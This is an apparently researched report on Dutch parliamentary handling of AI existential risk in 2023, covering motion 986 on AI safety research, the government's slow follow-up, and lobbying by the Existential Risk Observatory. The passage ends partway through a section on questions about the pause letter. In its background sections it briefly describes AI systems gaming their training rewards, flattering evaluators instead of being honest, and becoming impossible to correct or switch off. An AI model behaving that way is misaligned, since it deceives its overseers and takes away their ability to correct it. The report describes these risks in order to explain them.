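# AI existential risk in the Dutch parliament in 2023: motions, debates and lobbying

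## How the House dealt with AI at the start of 2023

The House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer, here "the House") is the directly elected lower house of the Dutch parliament. Its 150 members debated artificial intelligence (AI) repeatedly in 2023 and unanimously adopted a motion asking the government to encourage research on AI safety. Meanwhile, the Existential Risk Observatory (ERO), a small Amsterdam non-profit, was trying to persuade members that AI could cause human extinction. In January, however, the committee responsible for AI was mainly concerned with how the Dutch economy could profit from the technology and how to stop government software from discriminating.

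A coalition of four parties governed at the time, including Prime Minister Mark Rutte's conservative-liberal VVD and the progressive-liberal D66. Two members of the government were responsible for AI. Micky Adriaansens (VVD), Minister of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy, handled investment and the market, while Alexandra van Huffelen (D66), State Secretary (junior minister) for Digitalisation, handled public values and the government's own algorithms. The MPs who appear throughout this report are Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) and Queeny Rajkowski (VVD) from the coalition, and Danai van Weerdenburg of Geert Wilders's radical-right PVV and Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party (SP) from the opposition.

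### How a motion works

A motion is a short text in which the House states a view or asks the government to act. ProDemos' guide for schools, *Handleiding Controlerende taak van de Tweede Kamer* (2020), sets out the fixed pattern that motions follow. A motion starts with an opening formula, then gives the facts ("noting that"), the reasons ("considering that") and the request ("asks the government to"). Members argue their case and cite supporting reports in the clauses before the request.

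The process leading to a motion usually starts in a committee debate, where a few specialists from the party groups question a minister for a few hours. At the end, the chair reads out the minister's commitments. Members cannot table motions in an ordinary committee debate, so those who want to table one request a two-minute debate. This is a short plenary debate in which each member has two minutes, mostly to read out motions. The member who requested it speaks first. Members who skipped the committee debate need the House's permission to join in, as Paternotte of D66 did in a debate on arms exports recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2024).

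The minister then gives a verdict on each motion, such as "left to the House" (*oordeel Kamer*) if the government has no objection, or "advised against" (*ontraden*) if it does. Ministers can also respond in other ways. In the Tweede Kamer's *Eindverslag project Vermindering mijding van mondzorg om financiële redenen*, Minister Agema took over two motions after the chair had checked that no member objected. Agema wanted the member who proposed another motion to hold it back until a later debate, and would otherwise call it premature.

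The House votes on a later day, normally by a show of hands in which the chair counts every member of a party group as voting the same way. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Totstandkoming van het onderzoek naar voormalig Kamervoorzitter Arib* (2025), a record from September 2025, shows both common outcomes: the chair lists the groups in favour of one motion, then announces that the next has been adopted *met algemene stemmen*, by unanimous vote. Afterwards the government tells the House what it has done about the request, often in a few lines of a longer letter. Members who find the answer inadequate can raise it at the next debate.

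A motion does not bind the government, even if it passes unanimously, and a minister may decline to carry it out and explain why. The pressure to comply is political, because the House can withdraw its confidence from a minister. When every group has voted in favour, the minister cannot count on the coalition parties for protection. But a unanimous vote can also mean that the motion required no party to give anything up. If the text names no sum of money and no deadline, the government can satisfy it with something it was already doing.

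Members disagree about how much motions still achieve. In January 2025 the House discussed a proposal from the Christian Democrats (CDA) to restrict their use (Tweede Kamer, *Wijziging van het Reglement van Orde*, 2025). When the House resumed the discussion, the proposal's defender argued that complaints about the motion as a blunt instrument were old and widely shared, but acknowledged that several groups disagreed with them.

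### Existential risk and the harms the House knew

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI is discussed as an existential risk because some researchers expect systems that outperform people at nearly everything, often called superintelligence. If such a system pursued aims that people did not share, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off.

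AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. This is difficult because developers train many systems by rewarding results that score well, and a system can learn to score well in ways its developers never wanted. That is a nuisance in a weak system, but it could be a disaster in one that plans better than the people overseeing it. AI safety is a broader term for research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, although the 2023 motion uses it almost as a synonym for alignment.

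Dutch politicians associated the dangers of AI with the recent childcare benefits scandal rather than with superintelligence. The tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded ruinous repayments. It had selected applications for checking with a risk model that used nationality as one of its indicators. Officials had chosen this discriminatory indicator, trusted the outcome and left parents with little means of contesting it. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

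Discriminatory software and existential risk therefore call for different remedies. A government can counter discriminatory software by keeping a public register, requiring a human rights test before use and appointing a supervisor with the power to fine. Those measures depend on somebody being able to inspect a system and stop it. People worried about existential risk fear future systems that humans may no longer be able to inspect and stop. They usually ask for research, because nobody has a proven method to prescribe. Both concerns raise the question of whose values a system acts on, and alignment first reached the committee in 2023 through that question.

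### The WRR report and the cabinet's answer

The WRR's *Opgave ai. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie* (2021) framed the debates. The WRR, the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, is an independent body that advises the government on long-term questions. On 11 June 2018, the cabinet had asked it for advice on AI and public values. The report reached the House with the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2021) of 8 December 2021. A new cabinet was due by then, and the minister left the substantive reply to it.

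The council's main idea was that AI is a "system technology". The WRR's *Mission AI. The New System Technology* (2023), the English edition, compares AI with the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. Such technologies are used in almost every part of society, and nobody can tell in advance how far their effects will reach. A government therefore cannot deal with AI one application at a time and has to prepare for a long period of adjustment. In an online summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, the council warned that society could otherwise be "stuck with a technology that does not serve our interests". That sounds close to the alignment problem, but the remedy the council proposes there is an integrated approach with close government involvement.

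From the history of earlier system technologies the WRR derived five tasks:

- demystification, which means spreading knowledge of AI and correcting unrealistic images of it;
- contextualisation, or creating surroundings in which AI can work well;
- engagement of civil society and other parties;
- regulation that will last;
- positioning of the Netherlands internationally.

The report made ten recommendations and a closing one. The trade magazine Computable highlighted two, a standing meeting of ministers on AI and an AI coordination centre to provide knowledge for government policy. The centre became the main point of dispute in the House. The report also matters because the 2023 motion on AI safety research cites it on alignment.

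The cabinet took ten months to reply to the council. Its letter, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Kabinet, 2022), was dated 7 October and signed by six members of the government. In it, the cabinet accepted the idea of AI as a system technology and said its AI policy was about increasing trust in AI systems and making the most of opportunities. The risks it listed were a digital divide, growing inequality, and pressure on security, democracy, fundamental rights and competitiveness.

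The cabinet's concrete plans mostly concerned the state's own software. Government bodies would have to publish at least their high-risk algorithms in a register. A framework would bring together the existing guidelines for using algorithms, and an algorithm supervisor would start work during 2023. To regulate the market, the cabinet looked to the European Union's AI Act, then under negotiation, and to a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights. Neither existential risk nor alignment appears in the letter, not even in its summary of the WRR's findings.

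### Four members in a small room

The House's committee on digital affairs discussed this reply on 25 January 2023, about eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), the edited verbatim record, lists four members present: Van Weerdenburg, Rajkowski, Dekker-Abdulaziz, who also chaired, and Kauthar Bouchallikh of the green-left GroenLinks. Van Weerdenburg complained that a debate about the future was being held in a back room while everyone was paying attention to a plenary debate on the history of slavery.

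Much of the attention was on ChatGPT. That morning, Rajkowski and a colleague had published an opinion piece written entirely by the chatbot. Van Huffelen read out its answer to a question about the budget of the Dutch Data Protection Authority, and remarked that the answer was fantastic but had no content at all.

Van Weerdenburg attacked the cabinet's reply as eighteen pages of window dressing that had taken a year to produce, and wanted the coordination centre the WRR had recommended. Adriaansens answered that coordination already existed, through a committee of senior officials, a coalition of some 500 companies and institutions, and a new directorate at the Data Protection Authority. The minister also pointed to 230 million euros of investment in AI knowledge, innovation and talent. One item, ROBUST, is relevant to the later motion. It was a long-term programme of fundamental research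 on trustworthy and explainable AI, to which the Dutch Research Council (NWO) was contributing 25 million euros and the ministry 7.5 million. That field only partly overlaps with AI safety, because a system can explain its output and still pursue the wrong aim.

Alignment came up once, raised by Rajkowski, who had requested the debate and spent most of her time on economic opportunities. She wanted the minister to pursue three rules in Europe, and she put forward the third on behalf of the Party for the Animals as well. She said a possible solution was "value alignment AI", a difficult term for making sure that advanced AI always keeps acting on values that people consider important. She called how to build that in an important question. Her party and the Party for the Animals wanted ethical steering to come before such techniques reached the market.

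Adriaansens thanked the two parties for an "innovative suggestion" and promised to bring it into the European decision-making. The minister reasoned that the AI Act was meant to reduce the risk of serious negative consequences, so it made sense to see whether some form of value alignment would fit. Rajkowski did not press the point and later said she was satisfied with the answers. Value alignment was not among the five commitments Dekker-Abdulaziz read out at the end, so the committee had no agreed moment to follow up on the promise.

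Van Weerdenburg was not satisfied. She requested a two-minute debate to see what the House could still obtain with motions, and named the coordination centre as one likely subject. Rajkowski saw no need for it.

### Algorithms, registers and an older motion

Three weeks later, on 15 February, the committee met again, this time to discuss algorithms in central government. The second record, also titled *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (Tweede Kamer, 2023), lists nine members present, including Leijten but not Rajkowski or Van Weerdenburg. The ten letters on the agenda included government replies to Amnesty International on "xenophobic machines" and reports by the Court of Audit on the state's algorithms.

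MPs spent much of the afternoon trying to establish which algorithms the government was using. Bouchallikh noted that central government had registered fewer than 30, while the Court of Audit had counted at least 86. Van Baarle of DENK, a party that campaigns against discrimination, asked repeatedly how many high-risk algorithms there were, but Van Huffelen could not yet give a complete figure. Leijten wanted to discuss the more basic question of what the state should be allowed to do with algorithms, and brought up an Amsterdam system for identifying children who might turn to crime. Van Huffelen replied that the city no longer used it.

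The debate also showed that the execution of even a precise motion can still be in dispute two years after the vote. After the benefits scandal, the House had adopted a motion by Marijnissen (SP) and Klaver (GroenLinks) that told the government to stop using nationality, ethnicity and place of birth in risk models. Two years later, ministries were still finishing their inventories, and according to Leijten each used its own definition. The committee had appointed Leijten and Dekker-Abdulaziz as rapporteurs to follow the matter. Leijten objected to the government's choice of its own audit service to check the results, and Van Huffelen agreed to wait for the rapporteurs' proposal.

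A search of both transcripts found no mention of human extinction, superintelligence, losing control of AI or AI safety as a field of research. The closest remark in February came from Van Huffelen, who said that algorithms carry dangers for human rights and for how far "we still have control over our own lives". She was talking about the use of algorithms throughout society, not machines escaping human control. In January the state secretary had worried less about ChatGPT than about the opaque systems social media platforms use to select what people see. Some members may have thought about existential risk, but none raised it in more than five hours of committee debate on AI and algorithms.

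At the end of the February meeting, Dekker-Abdulaziz also asked for a two-minute debate on the government's "data hunger", its habit of collecting more information than it needs. Barbara Kathmann of the Labour Party (PvdA) wanted to use that debate to introduce a motion on the powers of the algorithm supervisor.

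## The motions of March 2023 and what the government did with them

The debates that Dekker-Abdulaziz and Van Weerdenburg had requested took place one after the other in the early evening of 28 March 2023. The first was on government algorithms. AI safety research had not prompted it, but a member who had almost run out of speaking time tabled the House's motion on that subject during the debate.

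### Seventeen seconds

Dekker-Abdulaziz spoke first. According to the Tweede Kamer's transcript, *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, she said she had requested the debate because she and her party were worried about TikTok. She thanked Van Huffelen for provisionally banning the app for civil servants and read out a motion, number 985, about which officials may see the personal data the government collects. She then read out a second motion, which became number 986 in parliamentary file 26643, on information and communication technology.

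Leijten asked her about the motion on personal data, but nobody asked what AI safety was. The speakers who followed returned to the subjects of the February meeting. Leijten described a fraud-detection algorithm in Rotterdam that gave high risk scores to single women on benefits with a second nationality. Van Baarle tabled four motions in his two minutes. He spoke of 28 algorithms in the government's register, but Rahimi, a VVD member, had counted 109 and wondered whether there were two registers. Members tabled eleven motions in all, and all but the one on AI safety were about algorithms already in use or the data behind them.

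### What motion 986 asked for

*Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2023) has six clauses. In the first two, which are hard to object to, Dekker-Abdulaziz states that AI applications are developing very fast and offer many opportunities as well as challenges. The motion has no "noting that" clause, and Dekker-Abdulaziz gave no figures or examples of an AI system that had behaved unsafely.

In her third clause, Dekker-Abdulaziz cites the WRR, which according to the motion had already warned that AI applications should be in accordance with "our norms and values within society". She names this "AI alignment" in brackets, but gives no title or page for the warning. The House had mainly been arguing about the council's advice on the coordination centre. By citing the WRR, she gave an unfamiliar English term the backing of the government's own advisers.

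The fourth clause concludes that AI applications can best develop according to the principle of alignment, "in accordance with our norms and values as human beings". The motion moves from society's values to humanity's within two sentences, without specifying whose values count if the two differ. It also does not distinguish between a system that violates Dutch norms and one that escapes its makers' intentions, although either problem can occur without the other. A risk model that does what a tax office wants may still discriminate, and a polite chatbot may have learned to please its evaluators rather than to be honest. The motion uses "alignment" for both problems, so the term covers nearly everything the committee had discussed in February.

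According to the fifth clause, new research "in this area" is necessary, which the motion equates with AI safety research. This is slightly inconsistent with the previous clause, because developers cannot simply develop applications according to the principle of alignment if they still need research to find out how to align AI. But the need for research is the most substantial claim in the text, because it treats alignment as an unsolved scientific problem.

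Dekker-Abdulaziz asked the government only to look into (*bezien*) how it could encourage new scientific research on AI safety, "for example" at an organisation like NWO. The government could therefore satisfy the request without starting a new programme.

The motion does not mention human extinction, superintelligence or loss of control over AI. It specifies no amount of money or deadline, and does not ask the government to report back. Other motions that evening did set deadlines. Van Baarle and Kathmann wanted government bodies to register all high-risk algorithms before the end of the year, and Slootweg of the CDA gave the government two years to make sure that citizens could see which algorithms and personal data were used in decisions about them. It is unclear from the transcript whether Dekker-Abdulaziz left out extinction for tactical reasons or because she had something else in mind.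 People worried about existential risk could still use the text, because the research they wanted is usually called AI safety research.

### Two sentences and a unanimous vote

After a five-minute break, Van Huffelen addressed the motions. The state secretary said in two sentences that number 986 proposed research on AI safety and that the government would leave it to the House. This description of the motion overstated the request, which was only that the government consider how to encourage such research, but no member responded.

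The motions on discrimination took much longer. Van Huffelen advised against six of them, usually arguing that the European AI Act or the government's own framework for algorithms would settle the matter. Van Baarle said he was fed up with handbooks and referrals and accused the state secretary of doing nothing. Van Huffelen answered that the government was working extremely hard and saw little use in separate Dutch legislation ahead of the European rules.

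The House voted a week later, on 4 April. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023) covers ten motions, leaving out number 985 because Van Huffelen had taken it over. The House adopted five and rejected five. Number 986 passed unanimously, as did two motions by Slootweg: the one with the two-year term and one on citizens' legal position when algorithms lead to mistakes.

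Motions that the government viewed favourably did not always pass unanimously. Kathmann's motion asked only for a study of whether expert teams with confidential access to algorithms could help combat discrimination. Van Huffelen thought it a very good idea and left the decision to the House, but the PVV, Forum voor Democratie (FVD) and three other groups voted against it. The motion on AI safety research met no such opposition. No party had yet taken a position on the subject that another might want to oppose, and the text referred to norms and values, which members could interpret as they liked. The record contains no explanations of vote, so the result does not show how many supporters had extinction in mind or knew what alignment researchers do.

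### Chatbots that wanted to be human

The AI debate immediately followed the algorithms debate. Three members spoke and each tabled one motion, according to the Tweede Kamer's transcript, *Kunstmatige intelligentie*. Adriaansens answered for the government.

Van Weerdenburg again asked for the coordination centre. She said that the technological revolution had arrived, as everyone had been able to see in recent weeks, and that new tools were appearing every day. Her motion, number 996, which Van Haga co-signed, asked the government to adopt the WRR's recommendation, carry it out and report on its progress soon.

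Rajkowski began by quoting chatbots that had said "I want to be human" and "please be my friend". She also mentioned a report in that morning's *De Telegraaf* about a suicide in Belgium in which a chatbot had allegedly played a part. She expected AI to help with staff shortages and health care, but these examples had alarmed her party. Her motion, number 997, asked the cabinet to list the ways AI could harm Dutch society. It also called on the cabinet to ask organisations how they were reducing the risks before the AI Act took effect, and to inform the House by the summer of 2023.

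Van Weerdenburg wanted to know what people had typed before the chatbots produced those sentences. She asked whether somebody might have told the chatbot that it was a person trapped inside a machine, and then asked how it was coping. Rajkowski conceded that this was quite possible, but thought that it should not matter. A chatbot should refuse a request for a discriminatory algorithm, Rajkowski argued, and its output should fit Dutch norms and values whatever the question. Van Weerdenburg agreed, but objected to talking as if AI could already "sort of autonomously think and talk", which she said it could not. Perhaps AI would get there one day, she added, "hopefully not".

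This was as close as either debate came to the subject of existential risk. Van Weerdenburg had a good point that a chatbot's plea for friendship after a suggestive prompt does not show that it wants friends. But her objection covered only present systems and left open whether more autonomous ones would be dangerous. Rajkowski's answer also holds up, because if a user can get a system to break its rules with a clever prompt, its developers have a safety problem whether or not it thinks. Neither member mentioned the motion on AI safety research, which Dekker-Abdulaziz had tabled in the same room no more than about an hour earlier.

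Dekker-Abdulaziz did not return to it either. She described big technology companies racing to bring the best AI application to market, and a country unprepared for fraud in education and changes in the labour market. The government's action plan for AI dated from 2019 and was far out of date. Her motion, number 998, asked for an integrated vision on the use, potential and risks of new AI products such as generative AI, which produces text or images.

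Adriaansens left the decision on both coalition members' motions to the House. Commenting on Rajkowski's motion, the minister said there were great risks "if we do not handle AI well". The minister again refused the coordination centre, for the same reasons as in January. Van Weerdenburg replied that she had never asked for an extra body and that the existing ones could form the centre, as long as somebody was pressing the minister. Adriaansens stood by the refusal but promised to monitor whether the present structure worked.

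Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz co-signed each other's motions before the vote, so the motions were renumbered. The table combines the votes in the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023) with the vote on motion 986.

| Motion | Members | Request | Verdict | Vote on 4 April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 986 | Dekker-Abdulaziz | Consider how to encourage AI safety research | Left to the House | Adopted unanimously |
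| 996 | Van Weerdenburg, Van Haga | Set up an AI coordination centre | Advised against | Rejected; VVD, D66, CDA, ChristenUnie and FVD against |
| 1002 (was 997) | Rajkowski, Dekker-Abdulaziz | List AI's harms, talk to organisations, report by summer | Left to the House | Adopted; only Groep Van Haga against |
| 1003 (was 998) | Dekker-Abdulaziz, Rajkowski | Produce an integrated vision on new AI products | Left to the House | Adopted; only Groep Van Haga against |

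The four coalition parties and FVD voted down the motion for the coordination centre, although opposition parties from the SP to the PVV supported it. It was the only one of the four motions that would have obliged the government to set something up.

### A year until the answer

The government took up the two broad motions first. *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Rajkowski en Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2023), the final version of the motion on harms, kept the deadline of summer 2023. A full reply did not come until 18 January 2024, when Van Huffelen, Adriaansens and Dijkgraaf presented the government-wide vision on generative AI in *Kamerbrief bij overheidsbrede visie generatieve AI*. As Minister of Education, Culture and Science, Dijkgraaf was responsible for research policy.

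One annex to the vision, *Overzicht moties en toezeggingen die betrekking hebben op de overheidsbrede visie*, lists the requests that the government considered answered, wholly or in part. It includes motions 1002 and 1003, a motion on the effects of AI on the ministries' own work, and a later motion on an advisory body. It also includes a promise to Van Weerdenburg of a study of AI's impact on society. To fulfil that promise, the government relied partly on a 2023 scan of generative AI by the Rathenau Institute, which studies the social effects of technology. Motion 986 is not on the list, although the vision would have been an obvious place for it, since the vision covered the risks of AI and the minister for science co-signed it.

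In December 2023 the ministry's list of outstanding motions and commitments, *Openstaande moties en toezeggingen*, still included the motion on AI safety research, with an answer planned for a general letter on digitalisation in March 2024. The same list assigned the motion on an integrated vision to the letter on generative AI, which set out the cabinet's thinking on advanced AI. Officials were therefore handling AI safety research separately from that letter.

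The letter expected in March, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024), is dated 9 April 2024, a year and five days after the vote. Its annex, *Moties en toezeggingen afgedaan met Verzamelbrief Digitalisering* (2024), lists motion 986 as the last of thirteen motions dealt with and refers to page 19 of the letter. The annex does not mention an amount or a research programme. In the letter's introduction, Van Huffelen highlighted successes that the House's requests had helped bring about, including tests of the security of critical functions, tools against ransomware and Dutch proposals included in the AI Act, but she did not list AI safety research among them.

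The letter was on the agenda of a committee meeting on 22 April, where members could question the state secretary about it. The record lists six members present, including Rajkowski but not Dekker-Abdulaziz (Tweede Kamer, 2024).

The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024) of 6 June, an overview of motions on AI and algorithms for the Senate, does not mention the motion. This is weak evidence of neglect, since the letter mainly answered senators and the government had already marked the motion as dealt with. The motion's language did survive. According to Van Huffelen, the aim was to use generative AI systems "in line with our values", and the cabinet would support four public dialogues on how much control humans have over AI.

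### Artificial general intelligence as somebody else's duty

The vision did cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as technology that performs at or above the human level in a wide range of domains, including reasoning, planning and learning. GroenLinks-PvdA, by then a joint group, found this part rather vague. Its members asked what the Netherlands was doing about AGI and whether the government was working on a strategy.

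The government's reply appeared in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024) of 27 June, more than four months after the committee submitted its questions. The government wrote that scientists agreed AGI did not yet exist but disagreed about whether and when it would. It would therefore monitor developments closely, and for the rest it referred to the AI Act. The act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to get round their safeguards in a protected environment. If a model showed signs of AGI, the dangers could count as "systemic risks", which the company would then have to identify and reduce.

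In its reply, the government mentioned no Dutch strategy for AGI. It also assumed that a company would know how to reduce the risks once it had identified them, although the research in motion 986 was meant to find that out. The government did not mention the motion, though it was relevant to the question.

The cabinet promised to report on progress on the vision by the end of 2024 and to consider whether it needed new measures. The December edition of *Moties en toezeggingen afgedaan met Verzamelbrief Digitalisering* (2024) marks that promise as fulfilled, citing page 3 of the *Verzamelbrief digitalisering december 2024* (2024), a nine-page letter on digital policy as a whole.

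### Research money up to 2026

In its written answers of June 2024, the government also described some of what the Netherlands was funding. The largest research effort it listed was ROBUST, the ten-year programme that Adriaansens had already mentioned in January 2023. ROBUST was to produce 17 new laboratories and 170 doctoral researchers in trustworthy machine learning. The government also mentioned open calls for proposals at NWO and at the Netherlands Enterprise Agency for digital innovation with AI. A Dutch language model, GPT-NL, had received 13.5 million euros, and a national laboratory for AI in education had received 80 million.

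How much of this is AI safety research depends on the definition. The government said it was encouraging research into responsible and transparent models, and called invented answers possibly one of the greatest obstacles to using language models safely. Such work would probably qualify under the motion's broad wording, though it overlaps only partly with the research that people worried about existential risk ask for. ROBUST cannot be a result of the motion, because it started in early 2023 and the committee had heard about it two months before Dekker-Abdulaziz introduced her motion. The government's answers on funding give no indication that the motion produced new money for AI safety research.

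Two years later, in June 2026, the House's committee on government expenditure asked directly what the government would do if AI became smarter than people, and at what point it would stop further development. Aerdts (2026), in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, replied that AI was gradually improving at more and more tasks, and that the cabinet was not preparing for one particular scenario. The law set no limit beyond which AI development was prohibited, though providers of the most capable models had to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. The answer was much the same as in 2024.

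The committee also asked about the AI Deltaplan, a November 2025 plan to strengthen Dutch AI. The Delta Institute, which was carrying it out, was working on a European research centre and an "AI Impact and Safety Institute". Aerdts said the latter would inform politicians about the effects of AI on society, which would make its work closer to the Rathenau Institute's than to laboratory research on alignment. When the committee asked how much money the government had set aside for the plan, Aerdts answered that the national budget contained none.

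## Lobbying, a petition and questions to the government, spring and summer 2023

Motion 986 asked for extra AI safety research, which the Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) had already requested. According to an ERO update on its results, ERO's writers had suggested such research in newspaper pieces in 2022 as one of the easier steps the Dutch government could take against existential risk. By the spring of 2023, ERO was also meeting members of parliament. Others were also pressing the government. An open letter from abroad called for a pause in AI development, and in June a group of well-known Dutch people published a petition.

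### Two opinion pieces and a target

Otto Barten, a physicist and sustainable energy engineer by training, founded the Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) in Amsterdam in May 2021. He had sold a start-up in smart charging for electric vehicles. In its first public introduction, ERO described its aim as reducing the risk of human extinction by informing the public debate. Barten thought hardly anybody was explaining the danger to a general audience because researchers were understandably busy with research. He believed that if more people knew about it, more talent, money and institutes would follow. He ran the organisation with a treasurer and a secretary on the board, and four others worked on research, marketing and a conference. The founders funded it at first.

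ERO measured its success by counting articles about existential risk in major Dutch news outlets, and aimed for a 25% increase. National print media had published seven in 2021 without its help. ERO added two opinion pieces, in *De Telegraaf* and *Het Parool*, and reported a 29% increase. An organisation can meet such a target by writing two articles itself, even if they change no reader's mind. On 9 March 2023, less than three weeks before Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled the motion, Barten, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Otto, also summarised a study of how well messages about AI and extinction persuade the American and Dutch public.

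To get its pieces into newspapers, ERO looked for academics as co-authors, hired a freelance press officer with experience in journalism and wrote to journalists interested in existential risk. It also held a drinks evening where journalists could meet people who worried about existential risk. Its staff had noticed that people learned about the subject mostly in personal conversations.

In 2022 ERO announced a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In *Losgeslagen superintelligentie*, an article in the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer*, van Heezik (2023) named the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as ERO's sponsor and reported that Barten now worked at ERO full-time. Van Heezik also listed Tallinn as a co-founder of ERO, which does not match ERO's own account of its origins. Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the pause letter, and owned part of the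 AI company Anthropic. These ties are relevant to the criticism that Dutch opponents later made.

### An evening without a sceptic

The Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) held its first public debate on AI at Pakhuis de Zwijger, a debate centre in Amsterdam, some time after the House adopted motion 986 on 4 April. It later described the evening in detail so that others could copy it. ERO wanted to reach politicians and people who shape public opinion, such as journalists and scientists. "The strategy was that the MPs would get influenced by the authorities", it wrote. By the time of the debate, ERO had a senior freelance press officer and a volunteer lobbyist, and had met several members of parliament or their assistants.

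The main expert was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, who spoke by video link and took questions. Two members of parliament, Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD and Lammert van Raan of the Party for the Animals, joined the panel that followed. The panel also included Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, Nandi Robijns, an AI consultant at Van Huffelen's ministry, and Tim Bakker, a doctoral student in AI. According to Pakhuis de Zwijger's *Existential risks of artificial intelligence*, the evening was about whether people could control an AI that can do any cognitive task as well as they can, and what policymakers could do now.

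Tickets were free, and ERO filled all 320 seats. It spent less than 2,000 euros, mostly on the venue, and two senior team members put in roughly four weeks of full-time work.

ERO had chosen not to invite a sceptic because it thought one might reduce its chances of achieving its goals, and because people could hear the opposing position in many other debates and articles. Several visitors said afterwards that they would have preferred more of a debate, because most of the panel agreed, but ERO still thought it had mostly made the right decision. The choice is understandable for an organisation that wants to persuade politicians, but it makes the politicians' reactions harder to interpret. Rajkowski and Van Raan spent the evening among people who shared ERO's concern, and ERO had sent them the moderator's prepared questions in advance.

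Both members initiated a follow-up meeting with ERO and the other panellists, and one proposed "what politics should do" as the topic. ERO found them quite open to the idea of existential risk, at least right after the debate. It did not expect them to solve the problem, since this was one of fifty issues for them and they probably did not yet understand it well. It hoped they would meet more experts and use what they heard when drafting questions and motions.

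### Did ERO bring about the motion?

In the same account, ERO noted that parliament had passed a motion on AI safety research before the debate, and did not claim to have caused it. ERO's conversations with members before the debate could have led to the motion, but it did not name those members, so Dekker-Abdulaziz may or may not have been one of them.

The motion's wording gives some support for a connection with ERO. Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) asked for the measure ERO had proposed and used the English terms "AI alignment" and "AI safety", which were common among people worried about existential risk and absent from the cabinet's reply to the WRR. But by March 2023 anyone reading about OpenAI could have come across both terms. The motion also relies on the WRR and does not mention extinction, the subject ERO exists to raise.

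In the January committee debate, Rajkowski had brought up "value alignment" on behalf of both the VVD and the Party for the Animals, the two parties that later supplied ERO's panel members. It is unclear from the record whether ERO invited members who already cared about the subject or had interested them in it before January.

Dekker-Abdulaziz did take part in ERO's second evening on the subject, joining Brakel and the activist Joep Meindertsma on a panel after a talk by Connor Leahy, head of the London AI safety company Conjecture. Pakhuis de Zwijger's *AI existential risk and what to do about it* introduced her as the member who had recently filed the motion, so this contact also came too late to explain why she filed it.

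There is little sign that the debate changed the committee's agenda. On 10 May the committee asked the government for a letter with an update on AI. *Stand van zaken brief omtrent ontwikkelingen AI*, by the committee's clerk, Boeve (2023), lists the subjects members wanted the letter to cover, including children's online privacy, the negotiations on the European AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty, and whether supervisors were ready. Rajkowski's later work on AI was just as practical. In June she and Van Weerdenburg reported to the committee on AI in the ministries' budgets, and in the autumn she co-signed a motion for a digital "rapid response team", listed in the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Digitaliserende overheid*. ERO could count the invitation to a further meeting as a gain, but in these cases Rajkowski did not ask the parliamentary questions about extinction that it had hoped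 for.

### Leijten asks about a pause

The pause letter, by contrast, clearly got attention in parliament. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on AI laboratories to pause, for six months, the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. The letter collected nearly 34,000 signatures, according to *High Anx-AI-ety*, a review of the year's warnings about AI. Elon Musk was one of the signatories.

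Dutch researchers did not necessarily share the letter's timeline. Leon Kester, who worked on AI safety at the research organisation TNO, thought people overestimated AI when they believed human-level intelligence was imminent. In TNO's *Giant AI goes down the European road* (2023), Kester said they also underestimated how much AI was already undermining science, education and democracy. TNO wanted large AI models to be developed as a public and accountable knowledge infrastructure, not in an arms race between technology companies.

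Leijten submitted five written questions about the letter on 30 March, two days after the plenary debates on AI. Van Huffelen replied on 27 June, also on behalf of Adriaansens. That month, an interviewee told Computable (2023) that parliament was asking so many questions about AI that Van Huffelen's officials hardly had time to develop policy.

In the exchange published as Leijten and Van Huffelen (2023), Leijten first asked whether the state secretary recognised the criticism that people were paying too little attention to AI's potential to disrupt society. Van Huffelen replied that some possible effects, such as disinformation and manipulation, were worrying, and that the speed of development brought uncertainty. Citing the WRR's finding that nobody can predict how new AI will affect public values, she concluded that the government should keep listening to society and learn as it went.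 That approach works if mistakes become apparent in time to correct them. The signatories who feared losing control of AI doubted that they would. Van Huffelen did not address this doubt, and the exchange does not mention extinction.

Second, Leijten asked whether technology companies should be allowed to settle the social issues that AI raises. Van Huffelen agreed that these issues deserved a broad public discussion and pointed to the AI Act as the European Union's way of taking charge. She also relied mainly on the act in her answer on international rules. She did not discuss an agreement with the United States or China, where a pause would have had to apply to stop a race.

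Leijten then asked for the framework of values that the House had requested in an earlier motion by her and her colleague Ceder. Van Huffelen said that several such frameworks already applied, including the constitution, and that officials mainly needed help using them. One code for digital government alone contained thirty specific values. The government was still working out how to connect the different lists, even for its own software. Her answer is relevant to motion 986, which treats "our norms and values" as something developers can align an AI system with.

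In the fourth question, Leijten asked whether Van Huffelen supported a pause in the use of far-reaching AI, whereas the letter had called for a pause in training more powerful models. The state secretary recognised the signatories' concerns and thought it good that they had raised them. But she wrote that their call was largely about future developments, while generative AI was already affecting education and spreading disinformation. She added that a pause would not solve those problems.

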